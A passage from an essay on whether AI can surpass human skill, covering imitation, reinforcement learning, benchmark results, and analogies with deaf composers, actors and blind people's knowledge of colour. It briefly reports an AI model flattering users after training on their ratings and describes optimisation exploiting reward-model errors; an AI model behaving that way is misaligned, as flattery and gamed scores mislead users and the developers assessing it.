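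Voting does not correct errors that the judges share. Suppose a common misconception makes all nine judges answer one question in five wrongly, and each is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is now right on just under 80% of questions, and adding a thousand more judges would not raise that above 80%.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the effect in chess by training small models to predict the next move in Lichess games, using only players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature near zero, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, but the model limited to 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from. The researchers explain the difference by saying that weak players blunder in different ways, which a vote can remove, while the better players' moves were less varied. They add that removing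 errors does not show that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

A model can learn the right answer from people even when most of them are wrong, if their wrong answers are scattered. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20% of a large set of invented facts. On a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 spread their answers over many alternatives. A model trained on the experts' writing got over 80% of the facts right.

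Specialisation can make an imitator more accurate on average than any of the people it learns from, even when they share misconceptions, provided that they mostly write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right on 90% of legal questions and 50% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer has the reverse record. Each averages 70%. If each writes nine tenths of the text in their own field, a plain imitator is right 86% of the time in both (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5). If they write equally about both fields, the imitator is right only 70% of the time. Cunningham points out that the same mechanism can also make an imitator less accurate, since the people who write most about a conspiracy theory may be the worst informed.

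Interpolation means combining knowledge that different people hold separately. Suppose one diner knows that a three-course meal costs £30, or £23 without the starter. Another knows the full price and that the meal costs £24 without the dessert. Anyone with both records can work out that the main course costs £17, but neither diner can do so alone. Cunningham suggests that a language model could similarly translate between two languages even if no one person speaks both, though in 2023 he knew of no explicit confirmation.

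Priors are the assumptions that a learner brings to the data. A model trained on centuries of astronomical records might pick up a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. It would still give the astronomers' answer if asked where Venus will be on a certain date, because it imitates astronomers, but it might give a better answer if asked to continue a log of actual observations. Cunningham had no clear example from language models, but he cited research going back to the 1950s in which simple statistical formulas beat clinical experts at combining a few pieces of information.

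Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but can't state. For example, many people can tell that a tune works but can't write one. A system that learns to predict their judgments can search for tunes they would judge to be good. In one experiment that Cunningham describes, researchers trained a model on people's ratings of summaries, and readers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. He cautions that the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters were told to reward. This method goes beyond strict imitation because the model learns from what people like as well as what they write.

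Reducing noise and combining specialisms can make a model better overall than any one person. Beating the best person on each question is a harder standard. Cunningham argues that meeting it would take interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. The claim that machines will surpass the best composers at composing and the best surgeons at surgery is close to this harder standard. In 2023, he found little evidence that models trained to imitate people had met it, but many tests could not have shown this because they treat human answers as correct.

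### How reinforcement learning and search leave the human record behind

Imitation also works badly on long tasks. A system that copies expert drivers has few examples of how to recover from a skid, because experts rarely skid. Each small error also takes it further from the situations in its data. Reinforcement learning trains a system on the situations its own choices lead to.

AlphaGo, which the company DeepMind built to play the board game Go, used both methods. DeepMind first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it through games against versions of itself. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Its 2017 successor, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi without any human games. Its training repeated the following steps.

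1. A network, which starts with random settings, looks at a position and gives a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win.
2. A search program explores possible continuations, using the network to decide which ones to follow and how good the resulting positions are. The move it settles on is usually better than the network's first guess.
3. The program plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules determine who won.
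4. The training algorithm adjusts the network so that its first guesses move closer to the search program's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual result.

The better network then improves the next search. This loop doesn't use human play, so it doesn't limit the program to human level. AlphaZero went on to outplay Stockfish, a conventional chess program that was among the strongest at the time and already far better than any person.

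Developers can train a language model in a similar loop, using a program to mark its answers to mathematics problems. Some correct solutions may follow a route that no person has written down, and the program still marks them correct. The model must first learn enough from imitating human text to succeed occasionally, because if every attempt fails, they all get the same score and the algorithm has nothing to learn from.

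### Mathematics and puzzles in 2025 and 2026

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on the original 50 problems, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, a figure that Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* also gives. That score is for a corrected set of 43 problems, which Epoch published in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The errors can't account for the rise, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the best model in 2025 would have scored only about 9% on the rest.

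The people who wrote these problems knew the answers, so a high score shows that a model can match many specialists at once, not that it can discover something new. An unsolved problem is a better test of discovery. OpenAI says in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks. This is OpenAI's own claim, but other mathematicians can check it because the company published the proof.

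ARC-AGI-3 is further from school mathematics. It consists of small turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal by trying things. People have solved every game. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, every leading AI system scored below 1%. The best score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Opus 4.6, according to R&D World. Less than six months later, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% on its semi-private set of games.

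That figure comes from the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software around a model that controls, among other things, what it can carry over from one move to the next. The Standard harness lets a model choose what notes to keep, and it gives the fairest comparison between companies. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In a run with that kind of harness, it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels it completed. The best human players may still be more efficient.

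Later scores on ARC-AGI-3 are higher. As of 17 November 2026, ARC Prize's results page lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These scores can't be compared directly with the earlier 62.7% because the harness makes so much difference.

ARC Prize also observed that Astra wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. As Guerzhoy reads him, LeCun objected to language models because they lack a world model. Astra evidently built something like one for small artificial worlds, though these grids of coloured squares are much simpler than a real environment such as a kitchen.

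### The need for a cheap and reliable score

A machine can mark millions of Go games, numerical answers and computer programs quickly and almost always correctly. It can apply the rules of Go to determine who won, compare a numerical answer with the right one, and run a program to see whether it works. The essay *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* states the general point that "the easier something is to measure, the easier it is to automate".

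Fiction has no such score. A competent reader who spent ten minutes on each short story would need about 167,000 hours to mark a million of them, which is more than 80 years of full-time work. Readers would also disagree. In some other work, the result is clear but arrives late. A company may need five years to find out whether its strategy was sound, and by then many other things will have affected the outcome.

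### Scores for matters of taste

For matters of taste, developers use a reward model, which is the usual name for a model that predicts people's ratings. Raters typically see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. The reward model gives each response a number *r*, and training adjusts it so that this formula fits the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

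If A scores one point higher than B, the formula predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time. The reward model can then score millions of new responses at almost no cost.

When people define what counts as success, that alone does not limit a machine to human level. Cunningham observes that a machine cannot surpass people at interpreting a sentence, because the sentence means what people take it to mean. But a machine could surpass people at producing things. For example, people decide whether a joke is funny, but a machine could still tell a funnier joke than any person ever has.

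The reward model makes mistakes, and optimisation favours the stories it overrates. Suppose half of the variation in predicted scores reflects how good a story is and half is random error, with both following a normal distribution. A story that scores four points above average will then, on average, be only two points better than average. Systematic errors do more damage. If raters slightly favour stories with a consoling last paragraph, training will lead the system to add one to every story, including those it ruins. Predicting the ratings perfectly would not solve this, because a paid rater who reads a story once, quickly, can't tell whether it is worth reading again.

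In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later wrote that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Users had rewarded agreement, and the model became more agreeable without becoming more useful.

Developers limit such effects by collecting fresh ratings and by penalizing the model when its output drifts too far from what it would have written before this stage of training. But the penalty also ties the model to its imitation of human writing, which is the limit reinforcement learning was supposed to remove. A novelist who surpassed all others would presumably write things that the earlier model was unlikely to produce, and the penalty would discourage such writing.

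### Whether success in checkable domains spreads

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code might still improve a system's fiction indirectly. Solving a long problem requires planning, keeping track of what has been established and noticing mistakes, and a novelist needs all of these skills. If the training does improve fiction, that would be evidence for a common cause of improvement across different tasks, which the claim that AI will surpass humans at everything requires. But this training doesn't reward moving dialogue, so a system might learn to keep a plot consistent without learning to make readers care about it.

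The best evidence that skills spread between tasks comes from tasks unlike the ones developers trained on. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 is much better than earlier models at controlling robots, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor, and beat most systems built specifically to control robots. But a simulator can check whether a robot has stacked the blocks, so this result only shows skills spreading from some checkable tasks to another.

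OpenAI also reports gains in professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the new Astra scores 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on the company's own test of consulting, finance and design projects, and passes a set of legal assignments at more than twice the rate of Fable 5.2. Graders of the legal assignments give zero for a serious factual error, such as an invented citation, which shows how people can make work that requires judgement partly checkable. These results are weaker evidence that gains spread beyond what a model was trained on, because OpenAI also trained the model directly on some parts of professional work, such as following a firm's templates.

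Other results suggest that ability can stay narrow. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a tiny model trained from scratch only on ARC's grid puzzles. After roughly four hours on one chip, it solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the first ARC benchmark. A single model of this kind solved only about 17% of the puzzles in the next benchmark, ARC-AGI-2. Broader models also show sharp drops between related tests. By November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small had reached 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on the games in ARC-AGI-3. For comparison, the best commercial model in December 2025 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 (ARC Prize, 2025).

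Users' preferences have moved much less than the puzzle scores. Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one, rates models using a formula like the one for reward models. In its late November 2026 ratings, reproduced in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Opus 4.6 has 1503 points and Fable 5.2 has 1502. Yet one scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 and the other 97.72%, a gap far too large for the harness alone to explain. The top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has 1527 points, which implies that users would prefer it to Opus 4.6 only about 53% of the time.

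One explanation is that the new abilities have not spread to the things most people ask for. Another is that most requests are easy enough for both models to answer well. A third is that voters can't tell when one answer is better. The votes can't show which explanation is right, and because they measure preference, they have the same weaknesses as any other rating.

A more direct test would be to give a copy of a model further reinforcement learning on mathematics and code alone, then have readers compare its stories with the original's without knowing which model wrote which. Commercial releases can't provide this comparison because companies change the training text, the human ratings and the reinforcement learning together.

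## Deaf composers and authors who write for readers unlike themselves

A system trained on people's text and ratings has only secondhand information about grief, fear and music. Many people doubt that this is enough to make art. Petzold (2024), who writes books about computing, asks whether an AI can compose blues "without ever having been sad", or a love song without ever being in love.

Some people have made things under a similar handicap. Beethoven could hear very little when he wrote his last string quartets, and adults who don't remember being two write books that two-year-olds ask for every night.

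### The argument by analogy

These examples suggest an argument.

1. Some people make excellent work for an experience that they do not have.
2. In place of the experience, they use knowledge of their craft and an audience model, which is a working knowledge of how other people will respond.
3. A machine could acquire both.
4. So lacking the experience does not by itself bar a machine from the work.

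The conclusion only removes one reason to expect machines to fail. The first premise is also ambiguous, because a person who lacks an experience may have lost it or may never have had it, and Petzold's questions are about the second case.

The argument has no recognised author. Newton (2025), in *Emotion Without Tears*, makes a similar one, though he doesn't mention deaf composers. He is a songwriter who uses AI to produce songs he wrote over many years, so he has a stake in the answer. Newton argues that listeners respond to features of the sound, such as tempo, phrasing and tone colour, and that the performer's state of mind makes no difference to them. He notes that a cello can sound sorrowful though it feels nothing. But a cellist has to play it, and a composer has usually chosen the notes. So the example shows only that the instrument need not feel anything, and leaves open whether the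 cellist or composer must.

Others use Beethoven to make different points. An essay on artificial creativity from the technology publisher O'Reilly asks whether a machine trained on all the music before 1770 could break with tradition as radically as he did. The songwriter Nick Cave, quoted in The Marginalian's *Music, Feeling, and Transcendence* (2019), draws nearly the opposite lesson from Beethoven's deafness.

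### What Beethoven could hear, and when

Most of the evidence about Beethoven's deafness comes from letters and visitors' reports, which Thomas, Dazert and colleagues collected in a medical review, *Aetiology of Ludwig van Beethoven's hearing impairment* (2020). In June 1801 Beethoven told a friend that his hearing had been getting worse for three years. He could not hear the high notes of instruments or singers, and when people spoke softly he heard the tones but not the words. In a letter to his brothers the following year, he dated the start to 1796. The musicologist Robin Wallace thinks it probably began earlier, since people who lose their hearing gradually tend not to notice at first. The table combines the medical review with Wallace's account, *Beethoven's deafness* (2018).

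| Years | Evidence about his hearing | Some works |
|---|---|---|
| 1798–1802 | Misses high notes and soft speech; constant ringing in the ears | Op. 18 quartets, first two symphonies |
| 1803–1808 | Still hears music quite well, but some sounds are painfully loud | *Eroica* and Fifth symphonies, op. 59 quartets |
| 1809–1814 | Gets worse; begins to use ear trumpets in 1813 | Quartets opp. 74 and 95, Seventh and Eighth symphonies |
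| 1815–1820 | Can follow speech into his left ear in 1815; visitors write their remarks down from 1818 | *Hammerklavier* Sonata |
| 1821–1827 | Hears a little in 1825 if someone shouts into his left ear | *Missa Solemnis*, Ninth Symphony, last quartets |

Reports of Beethoven's hearing in his later years conflict. A Swedish poet described him in January 1819 as deaf as a block, yet in 1820 Beethoven reportedly used an ear trumpet to listen to his nephew play the piano, and corrected the boy's mistakes.

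The best-known evidence is a story about the first performance of the Ninth Symphony, on 7 May 1824. In the usual version, which Thomas and colleagues repeat, Beethoven did not hear the cheering at the end, and a singer had to turn him round to face the audience. Theodore Albrecht, an American musicologist who is translating the 139 surviving conversation books, in which visitors wrote what they wanted to say to Beethoven, disputes this version. According to WKSU's *A Kent State Musicologist Discovers the Truth About Beethoven's Deafness* (2020), Albrecht thinks the singer turned him round during the second movement, when the audience burst into applause at the timpani while Beethoven was facing away from them and looking at the score. In an interview with McLeland (2019) in *Classically Speaking*, Wallace places the incident at the end of the same movement. Both newer accounts have Beethoven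 following the symphony by eye, rather than losing his place as he does in the usual version.

Albrecht also told The Observer, in remarks that Classic FM reproduces, that he believes Beethoven could hear faintly for at least two years after that concert. Part of his evidence is an Englishman's report from September 1825 that Beethoven could "hear a little" if one shouted into his left ear. The conversation books are imperfect evidence because Beethoven usually answered aloud, so they mostly record what other people said to him. His secretary, Anton Schindler, also added entries after Beethoven's death, although Albrecht argues for judging him less harshly in *Anton Schindler as destroyer and forger of Beethoven's conversation books*. Nobody ever formally tested Beethoven's hearing, as Hearing Health Matters' *Beethoven's Hearing Impairment and its Influence on his Music* also notes. The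 autopsy found that both auditory nerves were shrunken and that the left was much thinner, which seems at odds with the reports that his left ear was the better one.

The disagreement over how much Beethoven could hear matters little to the analogy, because on any of these accounts he wrote the Ninth without being able to hear properly what his audience would hear. A man who can hear a shout at close range still can't judge whether the trombones are drowning out the altos. Even Albrecht accepts that Beethoven heard too poorly to conduct and that he did not recognise the noise behind him as applause.

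### How he composed

Trained musicians can imagine sounds from notation. In *No, Beethoven Did Not Math His Way to Greatness*, McGowan compares this to composing the second line of a limerick in your head. You don't need to hear it spoken, because you have a lifetime of experience with the language.

Wallace argues that the deafer Beethoven became, the more he sketched and revised on paper. He rejects the romantic version, in which Beethoven retreated into silence, heard finished works in his imagination and wrote them down. Wallace links the work on paper to Beethoven's growing interest in fugues, in which several parts take up the same theme one after another, because a reader can see each entry in the score. In the *Grosse Fuge* of 1825, the parts cross in ways that are clear on the page but much harder to follow by ear. Beethoven also watched string players closely in rehearsal and corrected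 their bowing and speed. From 1818 he had an English piano at home whose frame carried strong vibrations to the keys and the floor, and two years later he had a metal resonator built to sit on top of it.

So he had substitutes for much of what he had once learned by hearing. He remembered the sound of an oboe, could see from the score how the parts fitted together, and could watch what the players were doing. To judge how listeners would respond, he could draw on his own responses to imagined music and about thirty years of performing in public.

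Beethoven's model of his audience may have mattered less than the second premise implies. Many of his contemporaries found the late works baffling. The *Grosse Fuge* was originally the finale of a quartet, and his publisher persuaded him to write an easier replacement. A composer who wrote only what he expected the listeners of 1825 to enjoy would not have written the fugue. Either Beethoven had a different audience in mind or he trusted his own judgement over theirs. The second possibility counts against the argument, because it means he relied partly on his own response to music.

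### Counting the high notes

In *Beethoven's deafness and his three styles*, Saccenti and colleagues (2011) looked for traces of hearing loss in Beethoven's quartets. They calculated the percentage of the first violin's notes above G6 (about 1,568 hertz) in the opening section of each first movement. The Strad, a magazine for string players, gives the results.

| Quartets | Written | First-violin notes above G6 |
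|---|---|---|
| Op. 18 | 1798–1800 | 8% |
| Op. 59 | 1806 | About 5% |
| Opp. 74 and 95 | 1809–1811 | Under 2% |
| Opp. 127–135 | 1824–1826 | Just under 4% |

The researchers suggest that while Beethoven still had some hearing, he favoured the middle and low notes that he could check in performance. Once he relied entirely on imagining the sound, he had no reason to avoid high notes, and he began using them again.

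If that is right, partial hearing constrained him more than near-total deafness did. But the evidence is thin. The lowest figure comes from only two quartets, and the late figure is only half the early one. The explanation also assumes that he was completely deaf by 1824, which Albrecht denies. Saccenti himself said that settling the matter would require a statistical analysis of everything Beethoven wrote. Wallace rejects the general idea that hearing loss determined the range of Beethoven's music. He points out that the movements of the *Hammerklavier* Sonata follow the range of whichever piano Beethoven owned when he wrote them. That explains the piano music well, but it can't explain the quartets, because the violin's range was the same in 1809 and 1824 as it had been before.

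### Smetana, and composers deaf from childhood

The Czech composer Bedřich Smetana is a clearer example, because nobody disputes that he was totally deaf. He lost his hearing within a few months in 1874, when he was 50. By December he had finished *Vltava*, a musical portrait of a river and now his most famous orchestral piece. He completed the cycle it belongs to, *Má vlast*, in 1879, and wrote three more operas. In the last movement of his first string quartet, from 1876, the first violin suddenly holds a very high E over trembling lower strings. Smetana explained that the note stood for the ringing in his ears that had marked the start of his deafness. He had found a sound that would give listeners some idea of an experience most of them had never had.

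Both men had heard music for decades before they lost their hearing. A composer who had never heard any would be a harder test. The Scottish percussionist Evelyn Glennie, who has had a long solo career and has also composed for television, had ordinary hearing until she was eight and was profoundly deaf by twelve. The American composer Gabriela Lena Frank was born with a severe hearing loss, and major orchestras and opera houses perform her work. But she has heard music through hearing aids since childhood, so she doesn't meet that test either. In *I believe you can feel Beethoven's deafness in his music*, Frank traces Beethoven's hearing loss through his piano sonatas, where the two hands move further apart and their parts become less alike over the series.

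Some artists born deaf work with sound in other ways. Christine Sun Kim makes drawings and performances out of musical notation, vibration and sign language, and the Finnish rapper Signmark performs in sign language alone, alongside hearing musicians. Neither is trying to write a quartet that will please hearing listeners.

No one who has never heard music has a place in the concert repertoire comparable to Beethoven's, but this is very weak evidence that no one could. Suppose that one person in a thousand is born profoundly deaf, that the repertoire contains 300 composers, and that deafness doesn't affect anyone's chance of becoming one of them. The chance that none of the 300 was born deaf is then 0.999^300, or about 74%, so there would probably be no such composers even if deafness were no obstacle. Deaf children have also had far less access to musical training, which makes the evidence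 even weaker.

### Writing for other people, and as other people

Alice Sheldon published science fiction as James Tiptree Jr. from 1968. She won major prizes and exchanged letters for years with other writers, including Ursula Le Guin and Joanna Russ, who thought she was a man. In 1975, less than two years before her identity became public, the novelist Robert Silverberg wrote the introduction to one of her collections. He dismissed as absurd the theory that Tiptree was a woman, because he found something "ineluctably masculine" in the writing.

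As a man, Silverberg was well placed to judge whether Tiptree's prose sounded like a man's, but he was not judging blind. He had seen the name James, and he knew that Tiptree had worked in military intelligence and for the government, which was true of Sheldon and in 1975 suggested a man. Other readers had evidently guessed that Tiptree was a woman, since Silverberg mentioned that theory to dismiss it. More than a century earlier, Dickens told the unknown author of *Scenes of Clerical Life* that he would have taken "George Eliot" for a woman if he had only the stories to go by. He was right, but one famous correct guess is little evidence of how often readers guess correctly.

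Sheldon's success shows that a writer can sound convincingly like a member of a group she doesn't belong to. She had spent years working among men and was a trained psychologist. In "The Women Men Don't See" (1973), the male narrator consistently misunderstands the two women he is stranded with, and the story works only because his misunderstandings are believable.

Every adult who writes for children has been a child, but few people remember anything from before the age of about three, so their own childhood is of limited help in writing for the youngest readers. Margaret Wise Brown, who wrote *Goodnight Moon* (1947), had no children of her own. She trained at an experimental school in New York where teachers wrote down how small children talked, and she tried out her stories on the pupils. The influential former head of children's services at the New York Public Library disliked the book,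 despite her career in children's books, and the library did not stock it until 1972. When the publisher Stanley Unwin received the manuscript of *The Hobbit* in 1936, he paid his ten-year-old son a shilling to read it and write a report, rather than relying on his own memory of childhood.

These people learned what children like largely by asking or watching children. A machine could in principle do much the same.

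### When readers from the group object

*The Education of Little Tree* appeared in 1976 as the memoir of Forrest Carter, an orphan whose Cherokee grandparents had raised him in the mountains of Tennessee. Its author was really Asa Carter, a former Ku Klux Klan organiser who had written speeches for George Wallace, the segregationist governor of Alabama. In 1991, when the book was a bestseller, the historian Dan Carter publicised Asa Carter's past, and the *New York Times* moved the book from its non-fiction list to its fiction list.

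Cherokee readers have said that many of the book's supposedly Cherokee words and customs are wrong and that its characters are stereotypes. But Rennard Strickland, a legal historian of Osage and Cherokee descent, wrote an admiring foreword for the 1986 edition. In *"Authenticity," or the Lesson of Little Tree* (1991), the critic Henry Louis Gates Jr. used the affair to argue that readers are much worse at recognising authentic work than they suppose. He recalled that the Black jazz trumpeter Roy Eldridge once bet he could tell Black musicians from white ones by ear. When a critic played him records without naming the performers, Eldridge was wrong more than half the time.

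Jeanine Cummins's novel *American Dirt* (2020) follows a Mexican bookseller who flees north with her son. It reached the top of the *New York Times* bestseller list, but many Mexican and Mexican American writers attacked it. One of them, Myriam Gurba, complained that the heroine is repeatedly shocked by facts about Mexico that would not shock a Mexican. Cummins had apparently given her heroine the reactions of an American visitor. Judging by its sales, she understood American readers very well, even though she had a poor understanding of the woman she was writing about.

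Carter's book also succeeded with the audience he had in mind, and only a small minority of its readers were well placed to recognize it as false. So a book's popularity doesn't show that its author understood the people in it. A language model could easily have the same problem. Outsiders have written far more about many groups than members have, and if those outsiders share a stereotype, a model that learns the most common portrayal will reproduce it. The model could more easily get the Cherokee words right, since that requires only a good dictionary.

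### Actors who don't feel the part

Beethoven was missing the experience of hearing, but Petzold's questions concern feelings, for which acting is a better comparison. The French philosopher Denis Diderot argued in *Paradox of the Actor*, a dialogue he wrote in the 1770s, that great actors do not feel the emotions they portray. His main evidence was that the best actors give the same performance every time and even improve, whereas an actor who relied on real feeling would be full of passion on the first night and worn out by the third. He also described how David Garrick, the leading English actor of the day, put his head between two doors and within seconds changed his expression from wild joy through terror to despair and back again. Diderot thought nobody could feel all of that so quickly.

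Newton makes a related point about singers. Strong emotion tightens the throat and unsettles the breath, so professionals rehearse a song until it no longer overwhelms them and then rely on technique. He concludes that AI starts at the point professionals reach through rehearsal, where emotion does not interfere with technique.

The critic William Archer asked a large number of actors how much they feel on stage for *Masks or Faces?* (1888), and many disagreed with Diderot, replying that they wept real tears. The psychologist Elly Konijn found more support for Diderot when she surveyed several hundred Dutch and American actors for *Acting Emotions* (2000). They mostly reported feeling concentration and excitement about the task during a performance, and much less often the emotions of the character.

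Even if Diderot was right about the performance, his actors had felt anger and grief in their own lives, and he allowed that Mademoiselle Clairon probably suffered torments while preparing a role before she could repeat it calmly. Newton's singers also begin with a song that upsets them. If that early feeling helps them find the right phrasing, a system that starts from their finished performance misses the stage at which they found it.

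The cognitive psychologist Keith Holyoak gives an unusually detailed account of what experience contributed to one piece of work. Holyoak (2026), in *Human versus artificial creativity*, argues that human creativity depends on emotion and personal experience, and he describes how he wrote a short poem about ageing and memory called "The Sifter". Its central image came from watching people search the ashes of burned houses after a fire had destroyed his own. One stanza recalls the moment when his newborn son first looked at him. The poem also compares a lost memory to "last year's first snowflake", and Holyoak notes that this image did not come from his own experience. He found the word "flake" in a rhyming dictionary, and it never snows where he lives. (Living without snow is different from never having seen any.)

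Holyoak gave GPT-5 the line of dialogue that had inspired his own poem and asked it to write one. Two poets who did not know which poem was which both found his more nuanced and GPT-5's bland. This comparison covers only one pair of poems, and it can't show that experience made the difference, because Holyoak worked on his for more than three months and GPT-5 took a few seconds. He also asked GPT-5 to interpret "The Sifter", which had never been online, and found nothing to dispute in its analysis. So although GPT-5's own poem was weak, it could describe what "The Sifter" would convey to a careful reader, which is part of what an audience model has to do.

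### What a machine has in place of a past

People can predict how an audience will respond to a passage in two ways. They can imagine the passage and notice whether it moves them, or they can generalise from how other people have reacted, as Brown did in the nursery school. Philosophers and psychologists who study how people understand one another call the first method simulation and the second theory. Composers and authors use both, usually without separating them. If a machine has no feelings, it can use only theory, so the analogy between the machine and these composers and authors depends on how much they relied on simulation.

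Beethoven had heard music for decades before he wrote without hearing it. Music-generating systems train on recordings, and software can play back a score immediately, so a machine has better access to the sound of its work than Beethoven had in 1824. But it may lack any response to that sound. Beethoven was in almost the opposite position, since he could no longer hear music but could still be moved by music he imagined. His deafness therefore poorly matches what people think a machine is missing. Diderot's actors are a better match, but they lack the feeling only during the play.

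People who write children's books were once children. A language model has no childhood to draw on, but it has the books themselves, transcripts of children's conversations and a great deal of writing by parents. Two-year-olds can't write, so most of the evidence about them comes through adults, and it is poorer than what Brown could see for herself. She couldn't remember her own infancy, but it may still have left her with some feeling for rhythm and repetition that she could use without knowing where it came from.

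Sheldon and her male readers had human bodies, ordinary emotions and a native language in common, and the difference between them was small by comparison. A language model shares the language, but in place of the body and the emotions it has an enormous number of descriptions of them, and writers tend to leave out what every reader already knows. A novelist who mentions that a character missed a step in the dark doesn't usually explain the lurch in the stomach, because readers supply it. Some writers do explain it, and a large enough body of training text will include many of those explanations. It is hard to establish whether they cover everything that readers supply, since the gaps would be in what nobody has thought to write down.

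All of these people could also find out how others responded to their work. Beethoven watched players and audiences, and Sheldon had her correspondents. An AI's developers can collect far more responses, in the form of millions of ratings, though a quick rating carries much less information than a long letter from Le Guin. The Common Reader's *How Beethoven Would Rage at the AI That Dares Finish Him Off* objects that AI music will not be "conscious of its audience", but concedes that its writer would probably not notice the difference when listening to an AI completion of Beethoven's sketches for a tenth symphony. The argument by analogy requires only that a machine can predict an audience's response, which it might be able to do without consciousness.

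The argument therefore applies to Petzold's blues composer, who has never been sad, only if other people's recorded reactions can do everything that a maker's own past experience does. None of these cases tests that premise, because each of these people had either had the missing experience or had others very close to it. Beethoven and Smetana show that the experience need not be present while the work is made, which refutes the claim that a composer must hear the music or an actor must feel the grief at the time. Their cases don't show whether someone could do the work without ever having had the experience. Better evidence on that comes from what people know about experiences they have never had, such as what people blind from birth know about sight.

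## What can be known about an experience one has never had

In 1690 John Locke argued that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He thought someone blind from birth might learn that marigolds are yellow and suppose that "yellow" meant how the petals feel. He also told of a blind man who said that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Colour makes a good test because nothing in touch or hearing corresponds to it, so people born blind can know about it only from what others say or what they work out for themselves.

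### What people born blind know about appearance

People blind since infancy know a good deal about how colours relate to one another. In a study described in The American Scholar, participants ranked 36 pairs of colour words by how similar the two colours were. The blind participants' answers were very similar to those of sighted people, but they varied more from person to person and tended to swap a few neighbouring colours, such as purple and violet.

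People born blind know less about the colours of particular things. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Each participant sorted cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers calculated how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile, and correlated the results. A correlation of 1 means two sets of judgements agree perfectly in their ordering, and 0 means they are unrelated.

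| Sorted by | Blind group and sighted group | Average blind person and sighted group | Average sighted person and sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

The result for colour is surprising because colour is the easiest of the three to put into words. Sighted participants labelled their colour piles in a word or two but struggled to describe their shape piles. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour.

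Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Nearly all the blind participants said that pigeons have feathers, but half said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Most sighted people picked the parrot when asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, while most blind people picked the giraffe. This kind of inference doesn't help with colour, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

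In a later experiment, reported in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) tested whether blind people understand why things have the colours they do. They asked blind and sighted participants how likely two objects of the same kind were to be the same colour. Both groups said that two stop signs probably would match and that two cars might well not, and they made nearly identical judgements about invented objects. But only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) gives the example of a blind participant who thought, wrongly but sensibly, that polar bears were black to absorb heat.

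People can also know an object's colour without using that knowledge. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* mentions an experiment in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables, yet did not consider colour when sorting them.

### How language models judge colour, sound and smell

Large language models have nearly the opposite strengths. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* that GPT-4 can give the colour of an aardvark or an axolotl. Smaller models sometimes answer that bananas are green, because people mention a banana's colour mostly when it is unusual.

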